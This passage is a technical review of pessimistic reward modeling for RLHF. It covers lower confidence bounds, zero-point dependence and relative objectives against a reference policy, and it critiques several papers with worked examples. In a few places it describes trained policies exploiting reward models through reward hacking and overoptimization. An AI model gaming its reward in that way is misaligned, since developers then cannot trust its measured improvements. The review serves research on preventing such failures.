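As the formula is written, adding even a fixed constant to every reward could change the order of responses. If y has reward 1 and variance 1, and y' has reward 0.5 and variance 0.25, their ratios of reward to variance are 1 and 2, so the formula favors y'. After we subtract 1 from both rewards, the ratios are 0 and −2, and the formula favors y. This happens because the formula leaves the multiplier that makes the probabilities add to one outside the exponential. The exponential should contain (r(x,y) − ν(x)) / (β σ²(x,y)), where ν(x) absorbs any fixed constant, but the variances still depend on where each ensemble member has its zero.

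Banerjee and Gopalan trained ten reward heads on a shared language model. For the preferred responses in four benchmark datasets, the median variance of the reward was above 3. The difference between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses also varied across the heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

They then trained 40 small GPT-2 policies with their method and 40 with ordinary PPO, at the same average distance from the reference policy. A larger reward model gave the reference policy a mean score of 0.19. The cautious policies averaged 0.22 with a variance of 0.012, and the ordinary ones averaged 0.34 with a variance of 0.06. The method reduced the variance but also removed most of the improvement. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about 39% of the cautious policies fall below the reference policy, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The researchers'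 theorem predicts that the cautious policies are less likely to fall below it.

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun and colleagues penalize each response in proportion to the overlap between its reward distribution and those of up to 10,000 earlier responses. They trained a policy with 3 billion parameters and tracked its progress with a second reward model, trained on a separate half of the preference data. With an ordinary reward model, the tracked reward began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With the overlap penalty, it rose until about step 3,000 and reached a higher peak. An ensemble of five models delayed the fall only slightly.

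They don't state a zero, although the overlap depends on each prompt's level. A response with a very high reward also overlaps with almost nothing, so it gets a small penalty unless its spread is large too, even though such responses are the most likely to exploit the reward model.

### A lower confidence bound for best-of-n

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (December 2025) derives a proper statistical bound for this purpose. The reward is θᵀφ(x,y), where φ lists the response's features and θ their weights. The rule chooses the response with the highest

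θ̂ᵀφ(x,y) − q √( φ(x,y)ᵀ S² φ(x,y) / n ),

where θ̂ is the estimate of θ, S²/n its estimated covariance after n comparisons, and q a multiplier from the normal distribution. Liu, Lu and Sun show that this bound equals the lowest reward that the response can have for any θ in an ellipsoid around θ̂. Each response gets its own worst θ, just as each response got its own adversary above.

The formula implicitly puts the zero at a response whose features are all zero, as the Bayesian linear head does. Suppose the only feature is length in hundreds of words, with an estimated weight of 0.1 ± 0.2, and the lower bound is the estimated reward minus one standard error. The candidates have 100, 300 and 500 words. If we count words from zero, the bounds are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and the rule picks the shortest answer. If we count from 300 words, the bounds are −0.6, 0 and −0.2, and it picks the middle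 one. If we count from 500, it picks the longest, although all three versions fit the comparisons equally well.

Liu, Lu and Sun also prove that the rule's expected shortfall, the reward of the best response minus that of the chosen one, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The core of the argument assumes that every interval contains its target. Then the chosen response's true reward is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best response. The best response's true reward is at most its upper bound, so the shortfall can't exceed the width of the best response's interval.

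This reasoning works for any zero, so all three choices in the first example can come with a valid guarantee, but the width depends on the zero. If C is the best response, a rule with A at zero can lose up to 1.02 by not choosing it, while a rule with C at zero loses nothing. If A is the best, the two limits are reversed. The guarantee requires data on how good responses differ from whatever is at zero, which is more precise than the paper's description that it requires data only on good responses, not on all possible ones.

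To test the rule, Liu, Lu and Sun trained a reward model with 2,048 features on pairs from the PRISM dataset. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model scored the selected ones:

| Number of candidates | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
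| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound did better every time, by between 0.7% and 2.2%. The researchers also added it to three other selection rules, which penalize distance from the reference policy or reward longer answers. With each of the four rules tested on five different numbers of candidates, the lower bound did better in 17 of 20 cases. Those cases share prompts and candidates, so they are not independent, and the table of results has no standard errors.

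The same paper computes the interval on a reward gap by adding the variances of the two rewards, because it treats answers from different language models as independent. But both rewards use the same θ̂, so their errors are correlated even if the texts are independent. Adding the variances therefore makes this interval depend on the zero too. In one example, two film reviews score 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the gap runs from −1.14 to 1.18. The researchers used such intervals to compare two language models on 805 prompts, counting an interval that included zero as a tie, and one model had only six more wins than the other.

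Some work makes the reference point explicit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose features are unusual compared with those of a supervised fine-tuned model, and adds a reference vector v to the penalty to capture such deviations more accurately. The reader then at least knows what the uncertainty is relative to. But if v is the same for every prompt, it doesn't represent another answer to the given prompt, and the reward measured from it still isn't a contrast between two answers.

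### When a rough penalty is good enough

A penalty on the reward can be useful even if it isn't an error bar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. They first standardize the reward and the error on a separate set of responses to put them on a common scale, so a reward of zero is the average for that set.

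The choice of this zero doesn't affect the result. The prediction error comes from the reward model's features, not from variation in the reward, so adding c(x) to the reward doesn't change the penalty or the order of responses to a prompt. Because the prediction error comes from the features, its size also isn't tied to the size of the error in the reward, so the result isn't a lower confidence bound in the statistical sense, although the paper calls it one.

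It worked well all the same. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The answer with the highest reward was correct 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.1% after the penalty. But choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error, and ignoring the reward completely, gave 80.3%. On harder mathematics problems and a set of varied reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward was better than combining the two:

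| Test set | Reward only | Reward with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Avoiding strange text evidently accounts for most of the gain here. A weak reward model makes such avoidance especially valuable.

The same defense applies to penalties that do depend on a zero. In the three-response example, C has a standard deviation of 0.50 or 0.51 whether we put zero at A, at B or at their average, and the rule rejects it every time. The choice among those zeros affects only how the rule ranks A and B, whose estimated rewards differ by 0.1. The harmful zeros are the ones that give weight to C. If a developer centers on ordinary, well-measured responses, almost any choice of them will reveal a response whose reward is far less certain than the rest, and the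 penalty may not need to do more than that.

We can't tell from the experiments how often this happens, because they change several things at once. An ensemble improves the estimate by averaging, even without a penalty. A penalty on a single response's variance combines uncertainty about the response's relative quality with disagreement about the prompt's level. It may also keep the policy close to familiar text, as a larger KL coefficient would. When researchers choose λ by the final score, a good result shows that some size of penalty helps, but not that the penalty measures uncertainty about the reward.

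For best-of-n selection, at least, isolating the effect of the zero takes little extra computation, because the developer already has every member's score for every candidate. The developer can center the scores on several different responses or averages, apply the same pessimistic rule each time, and count how often the selected response changes. Scoring the different selections with the gold model would then show whether the changes matter. If they do, then before computing a lower bound, the developer needs to decide what a response should be reliably better than.

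## Lower bounds on improvement over a reference policy

A developer who replaces one policy with another wants above all to avoid making things worse. This suggests putting the lower bound on the improvement over the current policy instead of on the reward of each response. The improvement is a difference between rewards, so it isn't affected by the fact that preference data don't fix the reward's zero point.

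### Subtracting the reference policy's reward

Let R be a set of rewards that are consistent with the comparisons, for example all those that fit them nearly as well as the best one. The relative pessimistic objective chooses the policy π with the highest value of

L(π) = min over r in R of { E_π[r(x,y)] − E_ref[r(x,y)] }.

Both expectations are taken over the same distribution of prompts, one with responses from π and the other with responses from the reference policy π_ref. The same reward r must be used for every response, whereas the rules for single responses allow a different worst-case reward for each response.

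Adding a prompt-dependent shift c(x) to r gives

E_π[r + c] − E_ref[r + c] = E_π[r] + E[c(x)] − E_ref[r] − E[c(x)] = E_π[r] − E_ref[r].

The two averages of c(x) cancel because c(x) doesn't depend on the response. This holds for every reward in R, even if each has a different shift, so neither the minimum nor the chosen policy changes.

The cancellation fails if the prompts differ. Suppose a reward has a shift of 5 for questions and −40 for poems. If the developer evaluates π on 60% questions and 40% poems, but π_ref on 50% of each, the average shifts are −13 and −17.5, so π appears 4.5 better even if both policies would give the same responses to the same prompts.

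Without the second term, the minimum has no lower bound, because subtracting 1,000 from every reward lowers every policy's worst case by 1,000 without changing any comparison. A method that drops the term therefore needs another limit on the rewards. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) maximize the worst-case reward itself and assume that all rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum.

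Suppose R contains every shifted reward that respects those bounds. For any reward in R, we can lower all the scores for a prompt equally until the worst response has reward 0. This lowers the policy's reward, and the result is still in R. The worst case therefore always gives the worst response a reward of 0, so the method bounds a policy's lead over the worst text anyone could write for each prompt, which few developers would choose as a standard of safety.

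A simpler version of their algorithm subtracts a separate width for each outcome, equal to the largest difference between that outcome's scores under two rewards in R. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and A is known to be exactly 1 better than B, A's reward can be anything from 1 to 10 and B's from 0 to 9, so both widths are 9. More comparisons between A and B won't reduce them.

### No worse than the reference

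The relative objective comes with a guarantee that takes three lines to prove. For the reference policy, the two terms are equal under every reward, so L(π_ref) = 0. If the developer allows π_ref as a candidate, the chosen policy π̂ has L(π̂) ≥ 0. And if the true reward r* is in R, then

E_π̂[r*] − E_ref[r*] ≥ L(π̂) ≥ 0.

If the procedure that builds R produces a set containing the true reward at least 95% of the time, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds even with few comparisons, but R is then large, so every other policy may have a negative lower bound, in which case the developer keeps π_ref.

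Subtracting β KL(π ‖ π_ref) from L(π) strengthens the result. The penalty is also zero at π_ref, so the true improvement is at least β KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref). If training stops before the maximum, at a policy with L(π̂) = −0.02, that policy can be up to 0.02 worse than the reference. A developer who can compute L(π̂) can check for a negative value and go back to π_ref.

The guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so a new policy that answers questions better may still write worse poems than the reference policy. It also assumes that some reward explains people's choices.

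Changing the reference can change the selected response, just as changing the arbitrary zeros did among A, B and C. Here the choice should depend on the reference, because the developer is asking to be safe relative to it. In that example, B and C each scored below A in at least one of the four reward models, so a developer whose users now get A, and who takes those four models as R, should keep A. If the reference is instead a policy that writes all three equally often, that policy has a bound of exactly 0, which is higher than the −0.17 for which the earlier rule picked C.

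### An ellipsoid of plausible weights

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work this out for linear rewards θᵀφ(x,y) with d fixed features. Their set R is an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, containing all weights θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f².

The matrix Σ is the average of (φ(x,y) − φ(x,y'))(φ(x,y) − φ(x,y'))ᵀ over the n comparisons, so it records the directions in which the compared responses differed. The small number λ keeps the matrix invertible. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true weights lie inside with probability at least 1 − δ if

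f = C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ),

where C is a constant, B limits the length of θ, and γ is the slope of the logistic function at an extreme reward gap. If gaps can reach 5, γ is about 1/150, which makes the ellipsoid 150 times as wide as a slope of 1 would. Near-certain votes carry little information about the size of a gap.

Write m(π) for the average features of a policy's responses. For any reference vector v, the lowest value of θᵀ(m(π) − v) in the ellipsoid is

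θ̂ᵀ(m(π) − v) − f √( (m(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(m(π) − v) ).

The chosen policy maximizes this bound. Its expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most 2f times the same square root, evaluated at the best policy. With suitable λ, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the comparisons provide information about the contrast between the best policy and v. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

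The example that introduces v uses two responses with features (1,1) and (1,0), the same features for which the Bayesian intervals on single responses mostly reflected the prior. With v = 0, the square root for (1,1) likewise grows without limit as λ shrinks, but it stays below 1 with v = (1,0).

The bound measures improvement over a policy only if v is that policy's average feature vector on the same prompts, m(π_ref). With a different v, the bound is again measured from a zero point that may not correspond to any response. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data. They add that subtracting v "will not change the induced policy". That is true for the plain estimate, because subtracting v lowers every policy's value by the same amount, θ̂ᵀv, but not for the lower bound, because the square root changes by different amounts for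 different policies.

### One misleading vote

The paper's example of why pessimism is necessary shows how much v matters. Four responses have the features y₁ = (1,1), y₂ = (1,0), y₃ = (0,0) and y₄ = (0,1), leaving out a third feature that is zero for all four. The true weights are −1 and 0.1, so y₄ is best. All but one of the comparisons people make are between y₁ and y₂, and the other is between y₂ and y₃.

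Although y₂'s reward is 1 lower than y₃'s, y₂ wins that single vote 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the limits on θ allow, to about 1.36. The plain estimate then ranks y₁ highest, though its true reward is 1.0 lower than y₄'s. More comparisons between y₁ and y₂ don't help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for any n.

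Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons between y₁ and y₂, and the ellipsoid extends 3 to either side of the estimate for the first weight and 0.03 for the second. After the misleading vote, the values are:

| | True reward | Estimate | Lower bound on lead over y₃ | Lower bound on lead over y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.54 | 0.07 |
| y₂ | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.64 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.36 |
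| y₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −4.26 |

With y₃ as the reference, the best response, y₄, has the highest lower bound. The proof that pessimism succeeds covers this case because it uses v = 0, and y₃'s features happen to be zero.

But y₂ takes part in every comparison, so the rule of thumb selects it as v. The lower bound then picks y₁, the same bad response as the plain estimate. It also picks y₁ in the other 73% of cases, when y₂ loses the vote and the plain estimate correctly chooses y₄. With y₂ as the reference, the pessimistic rule always loses 1.0, while the plain estimate loses about 0.27 on average.

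Both bounds are correct, since y₁ is 0.1 better than y₂ and y₄ is 0.1 better than y₃. The rule reliably improves on whatever reference the developer chose, but if that reference was a poor response, the result may be only slightly better.

### What a good reference needs

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes pessimism as accepting more underestimates in exchange for fewer overestimates. With a relative objective, the underestimates mostly affect policies that differ from the reference in ways the data don't cover.

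For example, suppose the reference policy writes all four responses equally often, so its average true reward is −0.45. After the misleading vote, the policy with the best lower bound writes y₁ and y₄ each about half the time. It always includes the second feature, because 10,000 votes have established its value, and includes the first about as often as before, because only one vote bears on it. Its average true reward is −0.40, slightly better than the reference policy's.

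Keeping the policy close to the reference with a KL penalty is a common substitute for pessimism, and Zhu and colleagues say their analysis supports it. But the penalty doesn't protect against the misleading vote. With β = 1, the optimal policy for the estimated rewards produces y₁ or y₂ 80% of the time, and its average true reward is −0.74. A larger β reduces the loss, but the policy is worse than the reference at any finite β because the penalty doesn't distinguish the well-supported second feature from the first.

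*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a range of methods for training a policy directly on comparisons can fail in a similar way. Even when the data cover good responses well, a single sample involving a bad response can lead these methods to a very poor policy. The paper concludes that keeping the divergence from the initial model small doesn't provide enough pessimism.

The currently deployed policy is usually the natural reference, since the developer can keep it if nothing else looks safer. A better reference sets a higher standard, but the guarantee holds only if the developer can choose that reference, so expert-written answers don't qualify if no available policy can write them.

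The reference also needs comparisons with the alternatives. In the example, 100 more votes between y₂ and y₃ would reduce the half-width for the first weight from 3 to about 0.3. If the estimate were near the true value of −1, y₄ would have a lower bound of about 0.8 even with y₂ as the reference. A developer with a poor reference may therefore need only a small number of well-chosen comparisons to improve on it.

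### How far the data reach

Zhan and colleagues use a set of well-fitting rewards that doesn't require an ellipsoid of plausible weights, which neural networks don't generally have. A reward belongs to the set if its log-likelihood is within ζ of the highest in a chosen class. In the earlier example with 73 votes out of 100, ζ = 1.92 allows reward gaps from 0.57 to 1.45, close to the usual 95% interval. A richer class of rewards requires a larger ζ.

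To measure data coverage, they compare errors on two kinds of contrast. For a candidate reward r, let

e(y,y') = [r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y')]

be its error on one reward gap. The coverage coefficient of a target policy is the largest value, over all rewards in the class, of

(average of e between the target policy and the reference) / (root mean square of e on the compared pairs),

or zero if that is negative. A large coefficient means that a reward can predict the collected votes well and still be badly wrong about the target's improvement over the reference.

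Suppose the target always writes A and the reference always writes B. If all comparisons are between A and B, the coefficient is 1. If half are between A and C and half between C and B, the coefficient is 2, because the two errors can add up. If no chain of comparisons links A to B, the coefficient is infinite. Zhan and colleagues prove that the chosen policy falls short of the target by at most a constant times the coefficient divided by √N, where N is the number of comparisons. Comparing A and B only through C therefore requires four times as many comparisons for the same bound.

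When the target is the reference policy, the numerator is zero for every reward, so the coefficient is zero and the theorem reduces to the no-worse guarantee. The paper therefore recommends using the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons as the reference, so that the chosen policy is at least as good as the source of those responses. Estimating the reference's average reward from a sample adds an error that shrinks as 1/√N.

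They also prove that coverage of the parts of a response isn't enough when people judge only the whole. Suppose no single step (a token, for a language model) is more than 1.1 times as common under the best policy as in the data. Over 100 steps, a whole sequence can still be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as common.

When the data are comparisons of whole sequences, no method can guarantee a small loss from coverage of single steps alone, however many comparisons it has. Such coverage is enough in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward for each step is visible. A dataset of comparisons may therefore contain every phrase of a good answer and still provide little information about the answer as a whole. If the data cover whole sequences up to a factor C, the worst-case loss of any method is still at least of order √((C − 1)/N) for large N.

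### Why the bound must hold for every policy at once

Maximizing a lower bound favors policies whose improvement the data happen to overstate. Suppose 100 candidate policies are all exactly as good as the reference, and the developer estimates each improvement with an independent error. Each one-sided 95% lower bound has a 5% chance of being above zero, so the chance that at least one is above zero is 99.4%. If the developer picks the policy with the highest bound, that bound is almost certain to be wrong, even though the bound for any one policy chosen in advance would be right 95% of the time.

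A set R that contains the true reward r* avoids this problem, because L(π) is then a valid lower bound for every policy at once, including policies the developer thinks of after seeing the data. The proof by Zhu and colleagues depends on only one random event, that the ellipsoid contains the true weights.

Requiring the set to contain all d true weights lowers the bound. When the estimates have a normal distribution, an ellipsoid that contains all the true weights with 95% probability extends √q standard errors in every direction, where q is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. √q is 1.96 for one weight, 4.3 for ten and 65 for 4,096. At 65 standard errors, few policies will have a bound above zero. Developers usually choose a much smaller set by trial and error, which may give good policies, but the 95% probability no longer holds.

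### A worst-case reward during training

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) apply the ellipsoid to the last layer of an existing reward model. During reinforcement learning, they repeatedly compute the worst weights in the ellipsoid for the current policy and train the policy against them. Their objective subtracts the reward of reference responses, which are the ones people preferred in the dataset, so it gives a lower bound on the policy's improvement over those responses.

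The penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g = m(π) − m(ref), b sets the size of the ellipsoid, and M plays the role of Σ. Because g is an average, independent errors on different prompts partly cancel. If the lead on each of 1,000 prompts has an independent error of 0.5, the average lead has an error of about 0.016. Penalizing each response separately would subtract the full 0.5 every time. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that their objective is less conservative than separate penalties.

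The matrix M is less suitable than the objective. It sums eeᵀ over the responses in the dataset, where e is a response's list of last-layer features, instead of using the differences between compared responses. For 100 comparisons of (1,1) with (1,0) and a negligible λ, this gives each single response a width of 0.10b and the gap between them a width of 0.14b, even though the votes provide information only about the gap. Changing the first feature's weight doesn't change any predicted vote, so no finite b can guarantee that the ellipsoid contains the true weights.

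This could do harm if a policy changes something that never varied within a pair. Suppose people compared lists only with lists and paragraphs only with paragraphs. Both formats would be well represented in M, so a policy that switches from paragraphs to lists would get a narrow bound, even though nobody compared a list with a paragraph. The bound would be wide if M used the differences between paired responses.

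Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on human preferences. GPT-4 compared their responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it contradicted itself or declared a tie. The test used 200 prompts from Anthropic's HH dialogues and 100 Reddit posts to summarize. The adversarial method's wins and losses were:

| Opponent | Dialogues: wins, losses | Summaries: wins, losses |
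|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
| PPO with reference rewards subtracted | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| Same uncertainty estimate, separate penalties | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| Adversarial method without reference | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

The last row isolates the effect of the second term in the objective. Adding it made a large difference on summaries. On dialogues, it led to 73 wins and 61 losses, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the uneven quality of the reference responses in the dialogue data.

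Subtracting reference rewards can't change the best policy for ordinary PPO, but it can make training steadier. On summaries, the adversarial method beat PPO with this subtraction by much less than it beat ordinary PPO. Some of the method's overall gain may therefore come from steadier training rather than caution.

These policies don't have the no-worse guarantee at a stated probability, because the researchers chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by watching the uncertainty and the reward on validation prompts. The KL penalty also pulls towards the fine-tuned starting model, while the bound is relative to the preferred responses. If a policy that wrote the preferred responses had a KL divergence of 20 from the starting model, its penalty would be 1 at β = 0.05. The trained policy could then be up to 1 worse in reward than those responses, even if the ellipsoid were valid and the optimization perfect.

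### A penalty that needs no explicit set

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid constructing R. Let ℓ(r) be the comparison loss summed over all N records. Their objective for a fixed dataset is equivalent to

max over π of min over r of { E_π[r] − E_cal[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ℓ(r)/α },

where the calibration policy π_cal is their name for what the policy has to improve on. A reward that fits the comparisons badly has a large ℓ(r), so it rarely gives the minimum. A larger α lets the worst case depart further from the data.

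Shifting the reward by c(x) changes the best achievable value by the average of c(x). To remove this effect, Mei and colleagues require the average reward under π_cal to be zero. This single equation covers all prompts together, so it does not fix the reward level for each prompt, but only the average of those levels enters the objective.

The formula behind Direct Preference Optimization turns the objective into a loss on the policy alone, with no need for an ensemble or matrix. The loss is the usual comparison loss minus αβ times the average of log π(y|x) over responses from π_cal, so training also rewards the policy for keeping the calibration responses probable. This counteracts a known weakness of Direct Preference Optimization, which can make both responses in a pair less probable.

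The guarantee becomes approximate. When π_cal is the reference policy, the argument used for L(π) shows that the trained policy can be worse than the reference by at most

(ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r̂))/α,

where r̂ is the best-fitting reward. For a model with d weights that the comparisons determine, the numerator averages about d/2 in large samples. Mei and colleagues set α = √N in their theorem. With 10 weights and 10,000 comparisons, the possible loss is then about 0.05. With 4,096 weights and a million comparisons it is about 2, which is too much to be reassuring.

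The experiments use ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL. Each correct answer is paired with each of three wrong ones, and the test set has 1,172 questions. The method's reported results are better than those of Direct Preference Optimization and a related method. The correct answer always wins, so the "votes" contain no noise, and the best-fitting reward gap would be infinite without some form of regularization. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method handles uncertain preferences.

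### Other forms of caution

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself cautious through an additional round of fine-tuning, then compares PPO with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to reward hacking, while the pessimistic one led to good policies so far from the reference that a KL penalty would have ruled them out. This fits the no-worse guarantee, which limits distance from the reference only where the data leave the improvement uncertain.

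A reward model trained to be pessimistic also needs a baseline. If fine-tuning only lowered the scores of a policy's responses while preserving the fit to the comparisons, a flexible network could lower all scores for the prompt by the same amount. This would change neither the fit nor the policy's incentive to write the same text. Subtracting the scores of reference responses to the same prompt cancels any such shift.

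*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes a reference term in its theoretical algorithm. Its working system instead normalizes and averages the scores of several reward models and keeps the policy close to recorded behavior. That system averaged 82.9 on nine simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 78.3 for the best alternative. This result supports the working system but doesn't test the lower bound in the theory.

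Yu and colleagues prove that their penalty on unfamiliar responses can improve on ordinary best-of-n selection in settings with linear or two-layer networks. They describe the setting as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language or rewards. Their proof compares two selection rules, so it doesn't give a lower bound on improvement over a reference policy.

A developer can test a policy trained by any method against the reference, using comparisons held back until training is over. If people prefer the new policy's response on 230 of 400 fresh prompts, its win rate is 57.5%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 62%. The ordinary multiplier of 1.96 is enough because the developer chose the policy before collecting these votes. A policy can win most comparisons with slightly better responses and still give a few very bad ones, so the developer should also read the responses that lost.
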